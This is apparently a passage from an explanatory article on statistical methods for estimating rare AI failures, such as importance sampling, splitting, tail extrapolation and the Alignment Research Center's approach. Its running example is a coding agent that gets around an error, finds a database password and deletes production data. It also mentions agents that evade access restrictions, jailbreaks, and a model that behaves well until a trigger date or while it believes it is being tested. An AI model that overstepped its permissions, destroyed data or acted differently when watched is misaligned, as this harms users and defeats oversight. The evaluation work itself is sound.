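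Chatterjee and Diaconis estimated that the number of tests needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of real failures differs from the proposal. Beh and colleagues refine this earlier estimate. For the coding agent, the formula gives about 3,200 tests with the good predictor, 125,000 with the poor one, and 100,000 with random testing. The company's 20,000 tests are therefore more than enough with the good predictor but far too few with the poor one.

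A simpler requirement is that the test produce many failures. If the expected number is c, the chance of seeing none is about e^−c. With the poor predictor, c is about 1.1, so about a third of such tests would give an estimate of zero.

### What effective sample size can detect

Statisticians often check a weighted sample by its effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted observations it is worth:

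effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size is n if all n weights are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the others. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) warns that a low value indicates a problem, but a high value does not show that the method is working.

In the coding agent's test, the effective sample size is about 10,200 out of 20,000 for both predictors, which is a good figure. The formula uses only the weights, so the result doesn't depend on where the deletions are. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) lists this as one of the measure's flaws, and another is that it can't assess how diverse the sample is.

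Restricting the formula to runs that ended in a deletion does not solve the problem. Nine deletions, each with a weight of 0.02, have a perfect effective sample size of nine out of nine, but the poor predictor's single deletion also has a perfect one, one out of one. The figure falls to about one out of two only when there is also a deletion on an ordinary task, and by then the problem is already evident from that deletion.

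*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a danger for any system too complicated to analyse, such as a self-driving car's software. An earlier version of the method, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), gives a mathematical example with two separate regions of failure and a proposal distribution aimed at only one. Nearly all the observed failures come from that region and have similar weights, so the measured error is small and the set of failures looks smaller than it is.

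To avoid this, Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a classifier to identify a region that contains every failure, even if it also includes many safe inputs, and sample from there. A weak classifier then makes the bound too high rather than too low. This guarantee holds only if making a dangerous input more extreme never makes it safe. That may be a reasonable assumption for the speed of an approaching car, but the coding agent's tasks can't be ordered from less to more extreme in this way.

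*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) suggests that testers who combine several proposals measure how many of them are distinct. This would show if five search methods had all converged on the same kind of failure, but it could not reveal a kind that all five had missed.

### Learning from weaker agents

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that a tester usually needs many failures to learn a good proposal. But a reliable agent produces hardly any. Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, addressed this problem in reinforcement learning by training the predictor on failures of weaker agents. An agent fails often early in its training, and developers can keep those records with no extra effort. The predictor's inputs were the starting situation and how far the agent's training had progressed. The researchers then used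 it to choose tests for the finished agent.

They tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car round randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body that had to stand without falling. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 attempts. A random test would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent had made during training.

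| | Random tests | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: tests to find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: tests to find one failure (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: tests to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: tests to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the number of tests needed for 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of three of the true rate. Importance sampling reduces this number 14-fold and 34-fold, compared with 198-fold and 3,100-fold for finding a single failure. The reductions are smaller because estimating the rate requires tests that reach every important kind of failure, not just one weak spot.

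The approach also helped choose between versions of an agent. Among 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training, random testing found no failures in 36, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing selected an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing selected. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the final agent was not a safe default choice.

A predictor trained on weaker agents will usually overstate the risk for a stronger one, but this does little harm because the proposal distribution depends only on relative risk. Halving or doubling every probability leaves it unchanged. If weak and strong agents fail in the same situations at different rates, the weak agents' failures are enough to construct the proposal.

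The transfer fails when the stronger agent fails in new ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, and saw a version of it when they restarted agents from the exact situations that had caused failures in training. This was often a quick way to make a humanoid fall again, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those situations while still falling from others. The problem may be worse for the coding agent, because Jha and colleagues found five harmful behaviours that became more common with each newer model, including getting around access restrictions. A predictor trained on older agents would have few examples of these behaviours to learn from and might rate the relevant tasks as safe.

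Uesato and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Testers can flatten the proposal so that it relies less on the predictor, and can design the predictor to give higher probabilities to situations unlike any in its training data. They can also run a random test alongside the guided one and use the random test's result if that test finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But the random test would not help the company with the poor predictor, because 20,000 random tasks would contain only 0.2 deletions on average.

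The results are convincing partly because the researchers could compare them with the true failure rates, which they had measured by running 5 million random tests on the driving task and 20 million on the humanoid task. A company that could run enough random tests to measure its rate of deletions this way would not need importance sampling.

### Using a less safe model as the proposal

Importance sampling can also change the distribution of a model's outputs while the input stays fixed. The quantity to estimate is then a single elicitation probability. Wu and Hilton had used the method on inputs, for a model that always gives its most likely next word. Angell and colleagues applied it to outputs by taking answers from a deliberately less safe variant of the model. Each harmful answer gets the weight

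w = (probability of the answer under the real model) / (probability under the less safe variant)

If the variant is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Anyone with access to the models can easily compute both probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to each token (word fragment) it writes, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities.

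The variant must be able to produce everything that the real model can, so Angell and colleagues blended the two. They also had to limit how unsafe they made the variant. A very unsafe one gives harmful answers readily, but these may be answers that the real model would hardly ever give, leaving few in the sample that it plausibly would. To find a good compromise, they compared candidate variants on a tenth of the queries and used the best one for the full set.

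Brute-force sampling exposed many rare harmful answers, but it used 10,000 answers to each query, or more than 3 million per model. Weighted sampling gave similar estimates of each query's elicitation probability with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 per query were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

There is little evidence below that level. The brute-force count covers 10,000 answers, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000 it finds one harmful answer on average and gives only a rough estimate. The comparison also left out queries with a count of zero, which have the lowest risk. For one query, the method gave Microsoft's Phi-4 an elicitation probability of 5 in a trillion. No feasible count could confirm this, and a proposal that missed the model's usual way of failing would also produce a very low number.

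A different check supports the higher estimates. Angell and colleagues reworded each query 25 times and estimated the risk of every version. They then drew 100 ordinary answers to the version of each query with the highest estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of these versions produced a harmful answer, compared with 11% of the original queries.

They also used their estimates to forecast the risk of queries they had not yet measured. If F(τ) is the share of measured queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

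1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1 measured query in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries does so is 63%. The researchers measured 30% of 7,725 queries and accurately forecast the worst-case risk among the other 70%. But the queries were rewordings of the same 309 requests and were divided at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can do so for new requests. The predictors that did well on familiar tasks did poorly on new benchmarks. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any τ above the highest value measured.

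For the coding agent, the same weighting would apply to a whole run. Responses from users and tools have the same probability whichever model is running, so they cancel out and the weight depends only on the text the agent wrote. Long runs make this weighting difficult. If the two models' probabilities differ by just 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token run differs from 1 by a factor of about 21,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the general problem that variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the proposal is well designed. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before replying.

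### Estimating failures that nobody has observed

Angell and colleagues needed examples of the behaviour to build a less safe variant, and some observed failures to tune it. If a failure occurs once in a billion runs, collecting such failures is as hard as the original problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by separating the definition of the failure from the signal that guides the search for it.

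Suppose the event is that a model uses a particular word. Almost every run will lack the word, and knowing only that it is absent doesn't help us find ways to make it more likely. But at every step the model assigns the word some probability, even when it writes something else. Iterative Unalignment uses a quantity like this as its search signal. It repeatedly samples from a copy of the model and adjusts the copy to raise the signal, with a penalty for departing from the original. The final copy becomes the proposal distribution. Only runs that contain the word count towards the estimate, so a crude signal does not change what the method measures.

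The penalty is necessary because making failures common is only half of the task. Yang and colleagues split the variance of an estimate from N runs, relative to the square of the true rate, into two parts:

relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the failure rate under the proposal, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal changes the probabilities of different failures. χ² is zero if every failure becomes more likely by the same factor. In the coding agent's test with the good predictor, the first part is about 0.11 and the second is about 0.97. Nearly all the variance therefore comes from the few deletions on ordinary tasks, which the proposal made less likely.

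Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 combinations of model, text length and event, with rates as low as about 1 in a billion. In most, the event was the appearance of a single token, while others required three tokens or a high score from a profanity classifier. The models were GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Both are tiny by current standards, but the researchers needed millions of runs to check the results.

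The researchers chose such simple events because the true rates can be worked out. Counting would take about 100 billion runs to measure a rate of 1 in a billion to within 10%. For a single token, they could instead add up the probabilities the model gave it at each step until it first appeared. Every run then contributes information whether or not the token appears, and about a million runs were enough to measure even the rarest of these rates to within 1% or 2%.

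Some tokens appear in only 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million of GPT-2's 50-token texts. For these, about 1,100 weighted samples put 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. Weighted sampling took about 37 minutes of computing time, including training the proposal, against an estimated 25 days for ordinary sampling. Across the three text lengths tested, the average saving for tokens this rare was more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy examined.

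The researchers scored the method by its 95th-percentile error because an average squared error can mislead. With the coding agent's poor predictor, most repetitions give an estimate near zero, which is off by at most 100%. The large overestimates that contribute most to the average are so rare that a short evaluation may contain none, so a method that nearly always underestimates can look accurate.

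Savings were smaller for events with several parts. The saving was 35-fold when three given tokens had to appear in order (a rate of about 1 in 800,000) and 11-fold when they could appear in any order (about 1 in 270,000). Part of the difference is because these events were also less rare, and the method saves more on rarer events. At rates of 1 in 10,000 or higher, training the proposal took more compute than it saved. The larger model needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 for single tokens of similar rarity.

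A deletion by the coding agent has several parts, spread over a run of thousands of tokens rather than 50, and there is no obvious signal to guide the search. Yang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command. They suggest using the probability of the command as the signal. This would also favour runs in which the agent lacks permission and the command fails, but those runs only waste samples, because they score zero under the yes-or-no definition.

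A signal that is too narrow does more damage. If it covers only explicit deletion commands, the adjusted copy may produce many of those but few of the other actions that destroy data, such as running an old clean-up script or applying a database update that drops a table. The observed weights could still look stable, but the estimate would reflect only the kinds of deletion the company thought of when it chose the signal.

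## Reaching a rare failure through intermediate steps

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that makes the failure common, which is hard to build for a failure that nobody has seen. Multilevel splitting, an older technique from physics and structural engineering, leaves the model as it is and approaches the failure in stages. The tester keeps the runs that have come closest to the failure, copies them and continues from there.

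### Multiplying larger probabilities

The tester chooses a series of events, each a special case of the one before, with the failure E as the last. The probability of E is then a product of larger probabilities:

P(E) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level m | level m−1)

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) illustrates the idea with coin flips. The probability of twenty heads in a row is about 1 in a million, but the chance that a run of heads continues for one more flip is always a half, which is easy to measure.

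For the coding agent, the six levels could be meeting an error, looking for a way around it, finding a password to the live database, connecting, writing a command that would erase a table, and running the command. If one run in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of the runs at each level reaches the next, the deletion rate is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million.

To measure this, the company starts 1,000 runs, of which about 100 encounter an error. It saves the complete state of those 100, including the files and the database, and makes ten copies of each. The copies develop differently because the agent's choices are partly random. About 100 of the 1,000 copies look for a way around the error, and the company copies those in turn. After six rounds, it has started or continued 6,000 runs. If the results at each level were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 23%. Ordinary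 testing would need about 18 million runs to be as accurate. The estimate is actually less accurate than this, because copies of the same run share a beginning and the last round may descend from only a few of the original runs.

Copying a run doesn't help if the model always responds to an input in the same way. In that case, the tester makes small random changes to the surviving inputs and rejects any change that puts the result below the current level. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the inputs in proportion to how often they would normally occur. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Testers often set the levels as they go, for example by keeping the highest-scoring tenth of the inputs.

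The estimate leaves out any failure that doesn't pass through every level. Suppose the agent also deletes data in 9 tasks per million by running an old clean-up script, without hitting an error or looking for a password. These runs drop out at the first level, so the company still estimates a rate of 1 in a million when the true rate is 1 in 100,000. It couldn't detect the mistake from its results, because a tenth of the runs would still pass each level.

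A score unrelated to deletion fails more visibly. If the company ranked runs by the number of files changed, six rounds of selection would produce runs that change thousands of files but may be no more likely to delete a database. The last round would probably contain no deletions, and the estimate would then be zero.

### Splitting partly written answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of splitting to text. The model begins many answers to one prompt, all with equal weight, and pauses at regular checkpoints. At each one, the algorithm sorts the partial answers into groups, makes the same number of copies from each group, and divides the group's total weight among its copies.

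Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial answers look harmless and ten look risky. After copying, there are 500 of each. The risky half still carries 1% of the weight, so each risky answer has a weight of 0.01/500, or 1 in 50,000. If five risky answers and no others turn out toxic, the estimate is 5 in 50,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Weighted Ensemble doesn't discard the harmless-looking groups, and all the text comes from the original model, so the estimate is unbiased however the partial answers are grouped. But poor grouping makes estimates vary widely from run to run, just as a poor predictor does in importance sampling. The best grouping would be by each partial answer's chance of ending in the failure, but nobody knows that chance, and a toxicity classifier's score on the first few words of a story is little guide to it. Liu and colleagues therefore grouped early text by the model's internal representations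 and later text by the classifier's score.

They tested this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The event was a story that the classifier rated as toxic. For one opening, a direct count over 1,048,576 stories gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The table shows 40 Weighted Ensemble runs, each with a budget of 14,336 samples. An efficiency of 2 means ordinary sampling would need twice as many samples for the same accuracy.

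| Basis for grouping | Error of the average estimate | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73% | 91% | 0.18 |
| Classifier score only | 50% | 6% | 0.38 |
| Internal representations, then classifier (three versions) | 1% to 4% | 3% to 9% | 1.0 to 2.2 |

The errors of 1% to 4% are smaller than the experiment could reliably measure. Single runs varied so much that an average of 40 runs would typically be off by about 25% or more. The direct count is also uncertain by about 28%, because it is based on only 13 toxic stories. The efficiency figures are more informative. Even the best version only halved the number of samples needed, and with either of the poorer groupings, ordinary sampling would have been better.

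Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to three requests it should refuse. The reference rates, measured from 10,000 answers per request, were 0.25% to 3.8%, and the estimates had errors of 14% to 26%. These failures are common enough to count directly, since the same budget of 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 3 to 39 of them.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the failure changes after the test. On another story opening, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, the Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Estimates from two methods that had built a proposal for the original event, including Angell and colleagues' method, were off by about 60%. A company that later decided to count erased backups as deletions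 would face the same kind of change.

### Learning which inputs are close to failure

Engineers who use splitting usually write the score by hand. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the score, which it calls a ruler, from examples. It converts each input or answer into a point in a model's internal space and scores the point by how close it is to known failures.

The first test measured how often a random disturbance to an image made a classifier of handwritten digits misread it. Trying a million disturbances per image gave an average rate of 4.03 in 1,000. Estimates from each of the five best rulers were off by an average of 0.3% to 0.4% of that rate, while an existing form of splitting gave an estimate of 9.6 in 1,000, more than double the true rate.

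The second test concerned jailbreaks, attempts to make a language model break its rules. Between 5% and 25% of attack conversations succeeded, depending on the turn. Wang and colleagues made this a rare event by assuming that only a small share of users are attackers. With one attacker per 1,000 users, the rate falls to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. The rarity therefore comes from that assumption, not from the model's behaviour. The best ruler's estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, though the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28% either way. A ruler that had worked well on the digits was off by 57%.

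A ruler marks out a region A of suspicious answers, which is not the same as the set of true jailbreaks T. The researchers correct for the difference with

P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of answers in A that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that fall in A. Calculating either one requires labelled failures. When the researchers moved to a different style of attack, the old correction left an error of about 42%. Refitting it on labelled examples of the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%. The company has no deletions to label, so it could not calculate precision or recall for its agent.

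Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds at whatever level the tester stops. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability for the levels the method has chosen. The guarantee limits overestimates but not underestimates, which are a greater concern for a company deciding whether to release an agent.

### Runaway answers from closed models

Weighted Ensemble and SCARCE both used a model's internal representations, which outsiders cannot see in most commercial systems. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only prompts and responses in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They studied two wasteful behaviours: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and almost endless repetition.

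RareTrap generates each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them by a fixed rule into 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary. It keeps the tenth of the prompts with the longest responses, slightly changes the numbers behind them, and repeats. For Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, the cutoff for the longest tenth was 330 tokens in the first round and 562 in the second. Of the prompts that reached the second cutoff, 39% produced a response of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.39, or about 4 in 1,000. Response length evidently worked well as a score for selecting prompts here, because getting past a few hundred tokens was much rarer than going from there to 20,000.

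Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest estimates. At high reasoning effort, it reached 20,000 tokens on about 0.034% of prompts. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and the same number of ordinary samples would contain about one response that long. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four combinations of model and behaviour. In each, RareTrap's average estimate over five runs fell within the 95% interval of the direct count. They do not claim that RareTrap is accurate for rates much lower than those they checked.

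These rates also don't apply to ordinary use, since few users type 40 loosely related tokens. When the researchers built the prompts from a different small model's vocabulary, Qwen3.8-27B's estimated rate of extreme repetition fell from 5.0% to 0.09%. A company using this method on its agent would have to draw prompts from a distribution that resembles its customers' tasks instead of using the artificial ones.

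### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, uses a series of models instead of a series of events. It needs a less safe variant of the model in which the failure is common. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method blends the two models' logits:

blended logit = (1 − α) × variant's logit + α × original's logit

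The blend is the less safe variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The tester generates answers from several blends and measures how often each blend fails. In the experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate was close to linear in α once the rate was below 50%. The tester fits a line to the log failure rates of blends that fail often enough to count, then extends it to α = 1. If the failure rate is 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

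Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They took harmful requests that the model had refused all 100 times and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The extrapolated rates distinguished these requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers.

The developers measured this by AUROC, which depends on how the requests are ranked, not on how accurate the rates are. The method also beat importance sampling in the test, but the importance sampling drew its answers directly from the unsafe variant. Angell and colleagues had needed to blend the variant with the original model and tune how unsafe the variant was, so a better proposal distribution might narrow the gap.

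The variant may also fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original coding agent deletes data by running faulty clean-up scripts in 1 task in 100,000, and by typing explicit commands in 1 task in a million. The variant often deletes data with explicit commands but rarely with faulty scripts. As the blend moves towards the variant, explicit commands become common and determine the fitted line. The company would then extrapolate to about 1 in a million and miss most of the deletions. Importance sampling with the same variant would usually miss them too, but its estimate is unbiased, whereas the only support for the straight line is that it fitted in the cases tested.

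### Estimating without finding a failing input

Splitting and importance sampling both have to produce the failure. The Alignment Research Center argues that this may be impossible for the failures that matter most. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A score based on the model's behaviour would not rise as the date approached, so splitting would have no intermediate levels to use.

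The Center proposes estimating how likely a testing process is to find a catastrophic input, even if it never finds one. A model that behaves well only because it believes it is being tested will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so a red team (people who look for inputs that cause failures) has a small chance of catching it. That chance would be far smaller for a model with no harmful intentions, so even a rough estimate could be enough to tell the two apart.

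The Center suggests getting such an estimate by following a probability distribution through the network. An analyst starts with the distribution of inputs, approximates the distribution of the first layer's activations, uses that to approximate the second layer's, and continues to the output of a catastrophe detector. The simplest version describes each layer by a normal distribution with the right averages and correlations. This is an approximation because a network's layers do not generally turn one normal distribution into another.

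This can work in principle because estimating the probability of an event can be easier than finding a case of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* illustrates this with SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, but the function scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that its output is effectively random, so the probability of any given string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

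### The comparison on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a model choosing one particular token as the most likely continuation of a random input. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of tokens from Python code. The true rates, measured on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs, ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs of the model.

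Two of the methods used importance sampling. One calculated how much each input token raised the target token's logit and sampled the helpful tokens more often. The other changed the input one token at a time, which let it find combinations of tokens that raised the logit together.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and extends it to cases that never occurred in the sample. The simpler one recorded how far the target token's logit was below the highest logit, fitted a normal curve to these gaps, and calculated the chance that the gap would be zero.

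The more sophisticated method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 inputs into about 4 billion combinations. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high for 1 input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, both are high for 1 input in a million. The sample would probably contain no such input, but the recombined pairs would give the right rate. Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, however, and if their extreme values tend to occur together, the true rate is higher than the estimate.

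Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the normal curve. The normal curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The first importance sampling method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. In *Low Probability Estimation*, a former researcher at the Center calls this a negative result for the Center's approach.

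### How the choice of score changed the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by its Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = (true rate / estimate) − ln(true rate / estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the importance sampling methods often returned zero because they found no input that produced the target token. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. To fit the curve, they needed the true rates for other tokens, which a developer would not have for real failures.

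Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this loss with one that stays finite. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times as large. Parulekar and Liu also weight each loss when averaging over many events so that the most common events do not dominate. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest estimate.

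They also introduced GA-AMLS, an estimator that applies splitting to a model's activations. It fits a distribution to the final activations, then moves in stages towards activations for which the target token has the highest logit. Small changes are easier to make to activations than to text, because activations vary continuously. The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Using a normal distribution instead typically made the loss during tuning about five times as high.

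On Wu and Hilton's models and events, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss at α = 1.5 for the one-layer and four-layer models, ahead of both importance sampling methods. It tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than GA-AMLS because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate rare events, and a higher α penalizes overestimates less. Wu and Hilton's ranking therefore depended partly on how they handled zeros, and activation methods can do better than they did in that ranking. A company that considers an unexpected deletion worse than a delayed release should choose the higher α before it compares methods, since α can change which method has the lowest loss.

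None of the methods was accurate for individual tokens. The typical spread of errors across tokens ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. Some of this spread is noise in the reference rates, because a rate of 1 in a billion produces only about four cases in 4.3 billion inputs. But Parulekar and Liu calculate that this noise is much smaller than the spread. GA-AMLS also severely underestimated some rates where its fitted distribution had the wrong tails, and it may count activations that no actual text would produce.

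The Center has since made progress on a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for wide, untrained networks with random weights. The method uses no samples and matches the accuracy of sampling with substantially less computation. Training adds structure that random weights lack, so the result does not yet carry over to a model like the coding agent.

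Even a complete analysis of a trained model would leave out part of the problem. Multiplying the rates of separate features works only if the features are independent, and the former researcher points out that they may be correlated in the prompts people write rather than in the model. The Center replies that an estimate need only reflect the correlations the model has learned. That might be enough to detect a model waiting for a particular signal. But the company needs to know how often a careless request, a working password and a missing backup coincide, which depends on its customers as well as its agent.

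## Extrapolating from the highest risk scores

Tail modelling uses an ordinary test instead of a search for failures. The company gives each test task a risk score, such as the probability that the agent deletes production data on that task. It then fits a curve to the highest scores and extends it to tasks rarer than any in the test. Traffic engineers use the same method to estimate how often crashes happen at a junction from the closest near-crashes there. No test data covers the extended part of the curve, so the forecast depends on the shape the company assumes.

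### Three shapes of tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the highest of n independent scores. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a stable shape as n grows, that shape must be one of three types, whatever the distribution of the individual scores.

A related result describes the scores above a high threshold u. Under broad conditions, the amount s by which a score exceeds u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

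P(score > u + s | score > u) ≈ (1 + ξs/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The tail is bounded if ξ is negative (the Weibull type) and heavy if ξ is positive (the Fréchet type). If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−s/σ), an exponential tail (the Gumbel type).

Suppose 1 task in 100 has a risk score above 10, and 1 task in 1,000 has a score above 12. All three types of tail can fit these two facts, but they have very different implications for rarer tasks:

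| Tail | Score of the 1-in-10,000 task | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.3) | 13 | 13.5 | 13.75 |
| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Heavy (ξ = 0.3) | 16 | 24 | 40 |

With an exponential tail, the score rises by the same amount each time tasks become ten times rarer. Each rise is double the one before with this heavy tail and half the one before with this bounded tail, whose scores therefore never pass 14. If the agent deletes data whenever the score is above 20, the forecast for 10 million tasks is one deletion with the exponential tail, about 260 with the heavy tail and none with the bounded tail.

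An analyst has to choose a threshold before estimating ξ from the data. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a low threshold leaves more scores to fit, but the formula may not yet be accurate that far from the extreme, while a high threshold leaves only a handful of scores. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates easily go wrong on language-model tests. It proposes checks, including how well the curve fits and whether the estimate changes with the threshold.

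### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues avoid estimating the shape. They convert each query's elicitation probability into a score whose tail they assume to be exponential, which reduces the problem to fitting a straight line. Their Gumbel-tail method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
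3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all queries that would score higher as i/(m + 1).
4. Call this share S and fit a straight line to its logarithm, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line. The score that 1 query in n exceeds is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The double logarithm spreads out the small probabilities and ensures that any score on the line, however high, converts back to a probability below 1. When ψ follows a straight line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time queries become ten times rarer.

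Suppose the company measures 1,000 tasks and finds that the deletion probability p is 0.0001 for the 1-in-100 task and 0.001 for the 1-in-1,000 task. Between the two, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The rest of the table applies the same reduction for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Task | −ln p | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
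| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.19 | 0.11 |

The riskiest task in a month of use would therefore have about an 11% chance of ending in a deletion. Averaging the probabilities along the curve gives the expected number of deletions. The riskiest 1% of tasks would cause about 55 deletions a month. About 30 of those would come from tasks rarer than 1 in 1,000, which would be very scarce in a test of this size.

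The company can also read the line in the other direction to get the behaviour frequency. For a task to have at least an even chance of deletion, −ln p must be no more than 0.69. The line reaches that value about eight steps beyond the 1-in-1,000 task, so only about 1 task in 100 billion would be that dangerous.

Small errors grow as the line extends. If the 1-in-1,000 task really had a deletion probability of 0.002, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 task would be 0.06 instead of 0.02. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this problem but does not remove it.

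To measure a probability of 0.0001 by observing ten deletions, the company would need to run the task about 100,000 times. But only the ten highest scores matter, so it can stop sampling a task once that task looks unlikely to be among them. The weighted sampling of Angell and colleagues would also reduce the compute needed to estimate each probability.

Extreme value theory does not explain why ψ should have an exponential tail rather than a heavy or bounded one. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Taking the worst of n queries is a crude form of optimisation, so they suggest that the risk of the worst query might follow a similar line. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but experiments are needed to test whether it works.

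### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that each of four models, two Claude models and their base versions, would respond to a request with one particular harmful sentence. They used the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

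For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal curve to all the ψ scores in the test. This curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail line depends only on the ten riskiest.

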